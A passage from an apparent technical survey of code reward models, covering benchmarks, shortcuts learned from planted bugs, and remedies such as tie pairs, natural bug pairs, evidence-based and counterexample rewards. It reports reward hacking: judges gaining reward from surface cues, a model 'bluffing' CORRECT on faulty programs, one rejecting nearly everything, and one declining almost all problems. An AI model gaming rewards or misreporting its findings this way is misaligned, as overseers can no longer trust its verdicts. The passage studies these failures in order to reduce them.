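|---|---|
| RewardBench | Bugs that people planted in correct solutions |
| RM-Bench | GPT-4o's own failed attempts |
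| Aletheia | Failed attempts by several open models |
| BigCodeReward | Answers that people voted against |
| Themis-CodeRewardBench | Mostly natural bugs, with some planted ones |

*RewardBench* takes its code pairs from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 problems in each of its programming languages. The correct solution is the chosen answer, and a version with a hand-planted bug is the rejected one. These are essentially single-bug pairs, so they don't test whether a model trained on planted bugs can also recognize bugs that weren't planted.

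Whether this hides a shortcut depends on the trace. Counting comments wouldn't help on pairs where neither program has any, but a dislike of certain edits could carry over. In an example that Wu and colleagues print, the function should return only the whole numbers in a list. The correct version is

```python
    return [x for x in values if isinstance(x, int)]
```

and the buggy one is

```python
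    out = [x for x in values if isinstance(x, int)]
    return values
```

The buggy version builds the right list and then returns the wrong one. A model could reject it because `out` is never used, without knowing what the function should return. Many reward models also do so well on HumanEvalPack that Paul and colleagues don't consider it a useful measure.

*RM-Bench* (2024) uses HumanEvalPack's problems but not its planted bugs. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and *RM-Bench* pairs an answer that passed the unit tests with one that failed. Only 228 of the 984 problems had both kinds of answer. Since the same model wrote both, and passing and failing answers have nearly equal average lengths, authorship and length are little help in choosing between them.

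*Aletheia* applies the same principle to lists of two to five programs, all written by one model, where exactly one passes every test. In its hard set, the wrong programs pass 70–90% of the tests, so their bugs are often subtle. A shortcut learned from planting should help little on either benchmark, though a low score could also mean that the bugs are hard to find.

*BigCodeArena* (2025) introduced BigCodeReward, which uses about 4,700 human votes and lets the judge declare a tie. It avoids traces of planting, but people may have voted for reasons other than correctness.

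Themis-CodeRewardBench has about 8,900 pairs, of which roughly 4,800 test correctness. About two-thirds of the correctness pairs come from bug fixes on GitHub or people's submissions to programming contests. Another 628 come from HumanEvalPack, and 724 come from a collection that draws partly on DebugBench, where GPT-4 planted the bugs. A single correctness score mixes natural and planted bugs, so checking whether a model handles one kind better requires separate scores for each source.

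Paul and colleagues found that most existing reward models did much worse on the GitHub fixes than on contest code. Shortcuts could cause this gap, but so could the longer, less familiar programs, and many of these models weren't trained mainly on planted bugs. Results from the Themis models don't show whether shortcuts are the cause either, because their training data also included GitHub fixes, although from earlier dates and different projects.

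Even a benchmark with mostly natural bugs can miss a model's dependence on surface cues. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and CodeScaler-8B, two reward models of the same size, scored 87.3% and 87.4% on the correctness part of Themis-CodeRewardBench. On *Aletheia*'s Python programs with misleading cues, they scored 57.7% and 75.4%.

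## Changes to data and training that weaken the shortcut

A builder who suspects that planting left a trace can change the planted pairs, switch to natural bugs, or reward a judge for its evidence as well as its verdict. Of the studies below, only two used planted bugs. *RightDiff* trained on single-bug pairs as part of a larger mix, and *Honesty Is a Race* trained on mutants shown one at a time. The other remedies were tested on chat data or natural code pairs, so their effect on single-bug pairs is inferred. Two-phase training and clean rows helped the detectors and repair models described earlier, but those experiments used planted bugs without preference pairs.

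### Making the two copies look alike

The simplest remedy for the comment trace is to strip the comments from both programs. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* trained one judge on natural code pairs with comments and another on pairs without them, then tested both on code with and without comments. The table gives the share of test pairs in which each judge picked the correct program. Guessing would give 50%.

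| Comments in training | Comments in test | Mistral Nemo | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63.0% | 59.5% |
| No | Yes | 59.1% | 53.3% |
| Yes | No | 55.8% | 63.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 52.1% | 60.5% |

Training without comments made Mistral Nemo about seven points better at recognizing correct code, but Mistral-7B four to seven points worse. On the average of correctness, efficiency and security, both models did better after training without comments, by about six points on uncommented code. These results favour stripping comments overall, but not clearly for finding bugs.

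Both judges trained without comments also lost accuracy when comments appeared in the test. Stripping comments stops the training pairs from adding a preference for them, but doesn't train a judge to ignore them. If the model already scores commented code higher, as the public reward model in *When Residualization Helps an Audit* did, it will probably continue to do so.

Sending both programs through the same rewriter equalizes more features at once. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* did this with commits from public Python projects. Llama-3-70B explained each change, discarded the trivial ones and then rewrote both the old and the new version, so both had the same model's layout and naming habits. But the model rewrote them with the better version already identified and with instructions to emphasize the change, so it could easily add differences of its own. The paper's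 controlled experiments don't include the same commits without rewriting, so they don't show how much the rewriting helped.

For single-bug pairs, it would be safer to rewrite each program in a separate request that doesn't mention a bug, and then run the tests again, because a capable model might repair the fault while tidying the code. If it turned the `0` in the faulty `last_index` back into `-1`, the pair would contain two correct programs, one of them labelled rejected. Rewriting also doesn't make the planted bugs more varied. If every bug moves the end of a `range` by one, that pattern will remain after rewriting.

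### Harmless edits labelled as ties

Another remedy is to leave the trace in the data and add pairs that teach the model to ignore it. The two programs in each added pair differ in the trace but are equally good, so the pair is labeled a tie. For `last_index`, the builder could pair the commented original with a copy that has the comment removed.

The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. With Δ for the difference between the scores, the full loss is

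$$
L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta) + \log \text{sigmoid}(-\Delta)\big],
$$

where λ sets the weight of the ties. One tie costs 0.69 at a difference of 0, and 1.55 at a difference of 3 in either direction.

The earlier model with two features, "no bug" and "trace", shows how much ties could help. When the trace was twice as strong as the bug (s = 2), training to a margin of 3 left the model with only a 14% probability for the correct program on pairs where the trace pointed the wrong way. Adding one tie for each preference pair, with λ = 1 and the two tied programs differing only in the trace, raises that probability to 93% at the same margin. The bug feature then contributes about 2.8 of the margin and the trace about 0.2. The preference pairs still increase the trace weight at first, but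 their effect weakens as the margin grows, while the ties keep reducing the weight. Training takes several times as many steps, because the model can no longer widen the margin quickly by relying on the trace.

#### Crome

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used this loss in their method, Crome. (Their printed formula subtracts the tie term, presumably by mistake, since subtracting it would reward unequal scores.) They started from UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs, and had a language model list the qualities that matter for each question, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrote answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The resulting preference pairs are much like a program and its bugged copy.

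Each tie pairs an unrelated question with two existing answers. Neither answer addresses the question, so the longer or better formatted one shouldn't win. This method doesn't require a list of traces in advance. For code, it would mean showing both versions of `last_index` in response to a request to sort a list. A judge that always prefers the version with comments would lose reward on such ties. But the ties wouldn't correct a judge that learned to prefer comments only when the program suits the request.

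On RewardBench, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, Crome beat RRM by only 1.1 points. Every version of Crome that included ties did better on average than one with only the new preference pairs, so the ties seem to help.

Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change in reWordBench, the collection of altered pairs that exposed the LaTeX-box trace. But the Crome judge's accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the original pairs to the altered ones, nearly as much as RRM's, which fell by 21.5%.

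Crome's test on code was only indirect. Its training data were general, and the main results combine code with maths in RewardBench's Reasoning category, where the Gemma judge scored 94.4% with Crome and 87.3% with RRM. The code pairs in that category have planted bugs, but the combined score doesn't show how much of the gain over RRM came from them.

#### Better ties for planted bugs

Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewriting the rejected answer to be as good as the chosen one while keeping its style. This version did best on reWordBench, but they note that the rewritten answer never matches the chosen one's quality perfectly.

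A builder can repair a planted bug while keeping the other changes made during planting. Suppose a language model changed `-1` to `0` in `last_index` and also dropped the comment. The builder restores the `-1` and leaves everything else as the model wrote it. The result behaves exactly like the original but keeps every stray difference from the planting, including any the builder never noticed. Tests can check that the repair worked, which isn't possible for a chat answer.

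These ties don't include the edit itself, because undoing the bug also undoes the edit. To keep a model from treating every backward loop that stops at 0 as a sign of a bug, the builder can add ties in which the same edit is harmless, such as the two versions of `last_repeat` from the reversal tests.

### Replacing planted bugs with natural ones

A dataset builder can also avoid the traces of planting by using bugs that arose during development. Many programs have a faulty version before a working one, and the two versions make a preference pair.

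#### Commits and revisions

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) was an early attempt. It used 20,641 pairs made from the rewritten commits. For another 41,595 pairs, Llama-3-8B wrote a program, and the larger Llama-3-70B reviewed it and revised it if it found a problem. The revision became the chosen program.

Before training as a judge, Mistral Nemo picked the correct program in 51.4% of test pairs. Training on commits raised this to 54.5%, training on revisions to 59.8%, and training on both to 63.0%. Commits may have helped less because programmers change code for many reasons besides fixing bugs, and the commit-trained judge was better at recognizing efficient code. Three human programmers voting together scored 84.9% on correctness, so the trained judges were still poor at finding bugs.

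The labels are also less reliable than those for planted bugs. No test confirmed that a revision worked, and Llama-3-70B itself picked the correct program in only 55.7% of the test pairs.

In the revised pairs, the larger model always wrote the chosen program and the smaller one the rejected program, the same kind of fixed authorship that Curci and colleagues studied. To test whether this mattered, the researchers also had one model write both versions. Accuracy on correctness was 58.9% when the 8B model wrote both, 60.7% when the 70B model did, and 59.8% for the mixed pair. Having one model write both programs barely changed this accuracy, but it lowered the average that includes efficiency and security.

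#### Successive versions from debugging

*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), also known as Target-DPO, took its pairs from a debugging process. GPT-4o wrote programming tasks, solutions and tests. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to five times, which raised the share of solutions that passed from 36.7% to about 67.5%. The chosen program was the version that finally passed, and the rejected program was a randomly selected earlier version.

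The first filter discarded pairs in which the changed lines of the rejected program were all comments, or in which the two programs had the same syntax tree. GPT-4o then removed pairs that differed only in things like formatting or variable names, leaving 59,302 pairs. These filters remove pairs with no real fix, but they keep pairs in which the model fixed the bug and also added a comment.

Their loss modifies DPO to count only the tokens on changed lines of the rejected program, while still counting every token of the chosen one. For `last_index`, it would reward the whole correct function and penalize only the line with the faulty loop. The table gives the average score on four sets of short Python tasks. All the preference losses in it include an ordinary fine-tuning term.

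| Training | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| Preference loss on whole programs | 75.4 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen programs only | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| IterPref plus one or two neighbouring lines | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| IterPref | 82.1 | 81.9 |

Training with the whole-program loss gave slightly worse results than no training, which adds to the evidence that DPO works poorly on near-identical programs. IterPref did much better, but fine-tuning on only the correct programs gave most of the same gain. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the rejected programs added only 1.5 points to a gain of about 17.

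When Wu, Li and colleagues restricted the loss to the changed lines on both sides of each pair, the model lost its basic ability to write code. This agrees with the earlier results, in which localized losses also needed a term to protect the unchanged text.

IterPref probably does little about construction traces, because it treats a changed comment in the rejected program as part of the error and rewards every comment in the chosen program. Its advantage is that one model wrote both versions while trying to make them work, so nobody planted a bug. But the model wrote the chosen program after one or more error messages, and models tend to add checks after a crash, which would make the chosen program longer.

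#### Passing and failing attempts

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, built training pairs from a model's own attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on about 24,000 programming problems with reliable tests, and kept the programs it wrote during training. In each pair, the chosen program had passed every test and the rejected program had failed at least one. They then trained a reward model on these pairs.

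CodeScaler also used correct solutions to other problems as rejected programs. A reward model can't identify these by their quality or style, since the same programs count as good code when paired with the problems they solve. Crome similarly pairs answers with unrelated questions, but it labels two misplaced answers as tied, while CodeScaler ranks a misplaced program below a correct one.

The next experiment was a hard test for shortcuts, because a model trained to please a reward model will tend to find and exploit its weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues trained new models with different rewards and measured how many problems they solved across four coding benchmarks:

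| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCodeRM, a code reward model | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| Running the tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

CodeScaler's reward worked better than running the tests, which would be unlikely if the reward model mostly relied on a crude surface feature. It also did much better than the Skywork model on *Aletheia*'s misleading cues, as described earlier. But the natural pairs may not be the only reason for these results. The training gave zero reward to any answer with broken syntax or several separate pieces of code, since a reward model might otherwise score such answers highly. AceCodeRM and CodeScaler also differ in ways other than the source of their pairs.

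Saving the programs a model writes throughout its training can create a new trace. The model solves more problems as training goes on, and its style may change too. Unless both programs in a pair come from the same stage, the correct one will tend to have the style of the later stages.

#### What natural pairs cost

Natural pairs differ in more ways than `last_index` and its bugged copy do. IterPref allows up to 20 changed lines in the rejected program, and two attempts at a problem may share almost no code. Length and style can then predict the label again, as length did in Eslamloo and Roy's real Java fixes.

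A builder can match the two programs by author, length and training stage, then run the surface-feature classifier on the remaining pairs. Strict matching leaves fewer pairs, and the model produces both passing and failing attempts only for problems it solves some of the time. Planted bugs avoid both limits, so a reasonable compromise is to train on many planted bugs and then on a smaller set of natural ones. He and colleagues did this with their detectors, though their results come from judging single programs rather than pairs.

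### Rewarding a judge for the right reasons

*RightDiff* leaves the pairs unchanged, unlike the remedies so far, and instead changes what a judge must do to earn its reward. The judge first lists the differences between the two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, compares the answers on each, and names a winner.

During reinforcement learning, a second model compares the judge's stated differences and criteria with a reference list. The reward is

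$$
R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times R_{\text{alignment}}.
$$

R_outcome is 1 for the right winner and 0 for the wrong one. R_alignment is the sum of the match scores, each between 0 and 1, divided by K, the number of items on the reference list. Each of the judge's claims can match only one item, and only the first K claims count, so the judge can't raise its score by listing extra claims.

Suppose the reference list for `last_index` has two items: the faulty loop never checks position 0, and a correct answer has to check every position. A judge names the right winner and makes three claims, first about a missing comment, then that the loop stops too early, and last about variable names. Only the first two claims count. If the second matches a reference item with a score of 0.9, the reward is 0.9/2 = 0.45. A judge that mentions only the comment gets no reward, even if it names the right winner.

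A large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the reference lists without access to the label, and the researchers kept a list only if the model then chose the labelled winner. They used 50,000 pairs for ordinary fine-tuning and 5,000 for reinforcement learning, drawn from chat, maths and code data that included Code-Preference-Pairs.

They then trained versions with parts of the reward removed. "Spurious" is the share of verdicts that were correct but lacked matching evidence.

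| Training of the 8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Rewards added, not multiplied | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| No limit on the number of claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| One claim may match several items | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
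| Full reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

The verdict-only row is some of the clearest evidence that rewarding verdicts alone encourages shortcuts. Spurious verdicts nearly doubled compared with fine-tuning only, and the score fell on RM-Bench, which uses attractive style to mislead judges. The RewardBench score rose, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

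The drop in spurious verdicts under the full reward is weaker evidence than it looks, because that reward trains the judge on nearly the same thing this measure counts. The rise on RM-Bench from 71.8% to 76.1% is better evidence, since that benchmark scores only the choice of answer. In a separate test on data where human annotators had agreed on a preference and explained it, the judge recovered 79.6% of the main reasons with the full reward, compared with 54.1% when only the verdict was rewarded.

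The results on code are much weaker. On the code part of RM-Bench, *RightDiff*'s 8B judge scored 63.2%, while GPT-4o scored 63.6% and two other judges of the same size scored 65.5% and 66.6%. *RightDiff* reports no separate result for Code-Preference-Pairs, so it isn't known whether the reward stopped the judge from using the comments in that dataset.

The reference lists may be the weak point on code. A language model that misses an off-by-one error can still choose the labelled winner for some other reason, and the judge would then earn reward for repeating the reason on that model's list. Whoever plants a bug already knows the fault and could write the list from the edit, which would give *RightDiff*'s reward a more reliable reference than it has for most chat answers.

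### Paying for an input that breaks the program

A stated reason can be plausible and wrong, but running a program on a particular input settles whether it fails there. The counterexample reward in *Honesty Is a Race*, described earlier, depends on this. Its 7,358 mutants come from 726 problems in MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with solutions, and each mutant differs from the original solution in one place. One of them comes from a function that finds the nth term of a sequence with equal steps:

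```python
    tn = a + (n - 1) * d   # original
    tn = a + (n - 2) * d   # mutant
```

On the call `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`, the original returns 9 and the mutant returns 7, so a model that submits this call as a counterexample earns the reward. The training set had 11,076 prompts from 545 of the problems, and the researchers balanced it by repeating the correct programs.

A model can't tell from a trace such as odd spacing which call will break a program, but it hardly has to search for one when the bug is easy. Any call to `tn_ap` with a nonzero step exposes the mutant above. Suppose a model recognizes every mutant by its spacing and always submits some ordinary call. If such calls break two-thirds of the mutants and the reward for a working counterexample is 0.82, as in one of the runs, the model gets an average reward of about 0.54 per mutant. Answering CORRECT would get it 0.30. If ordinary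 calls break only one mutant in ten, the same strategy averages 0.08, so the trace doesn't help unless the model also works out where the program fails. `last_index` is closer to this case, because its mutant fails only when the value occurs at position 0 and nowhere else. The reward therefore blocks the shortcut best when the bugs are subtle, and a builder can select subtle bugs by keeping mutants that fail few of their tests.

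#### Bluffing and declining

A model can still avoid having to find the bug by answering CORRECT on a faulty program, which the researchers call bluffing. The table shows how bluffing depends on the ratio described earlier, between the average reward for reporting a bug in a faulty program and the guaranteed reward for CORRECT. The results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with one run per setting.

| Pay ratio | Faulty programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
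|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |
| 1.25, trained on faulty programs only | 100% | 0% |

Just below a ratio of 1, the model learned to bluff on everything. At 1.25 it also fell to 0% before it began to recover, because it still earned rewards for answering CORRECT on the correct programs in the training set. Removing those programs prevented the fall, but within 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy. The balance of correct and faulty programs therefore matters as much as the check on the counterexample.

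The best setting, a ratio of 2, improved the model only modestly. The share of faulty programs it recognized rose by eight percentage points, and the share of its counterexamples that worked rose from about 73% to 80%. The test mutants came from the same rules as the training mutants, so these gains don't show that the model improved on natural bugs.

The researchers also tested whether bluffing models still represent the right answer internally, using a logic task instead of code. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning, could still tell the two kinds of problem apart afterwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, even though the models' answers no longer reflected the difference.

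Allowing "I don't know" as an answer gives the model another way to avoid solving the problem. The researchers tried this only on school maths problems, with a penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty was high, the model declined at least 99% of the problems, including all those it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training.

#### The same reward on natural bugs

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, used a similar reward with natural bugs. Their judge, Arbiter, has 35 billion parameters and can run code while it examines a program. It was trained on 20,000 attempts by language models at programming contest problems, of which 85% were wrong. Nearly half of the wrong attempts scored between 76 and 99 on the official tests, so an ordinary input would often fail to trigger their bugs.

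The first attempt rewarded only the verdict. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate set of problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge also almost stopped running code, as its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Nobody had planted the bugs in this data, but so many of the programs were wrong that the judge had a shortcut: it could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything.

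In the final version, a correct rejection earns only 0.05. The judge can get another 0.15 for a legal but harmless input, and 0.75 for one that breaks the program. The last 0.05 is for naming the type of failure. After this training, the share of faulty programs the judge could break rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. On a new benchmark that also contains correct programs, its verdicts were right 87.4% of the time, up from 71.4%. This is good evidence that the counterexample reward teaches a model to find natural bugs, although Deng and colleagues never used planted ones.

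The judge still needs no evidence to accept a program, since no single input can prove a program correct. Deng and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.5 for each faulty program the judge accepted. On the harder half of the benchmark, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

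Both counterexample rewards need programs that run on their own and a trusted solution to compare them with. They suit contest problems and short functions, but can't be used on much of the real code for which Paul and colleagues wanted a reward model.
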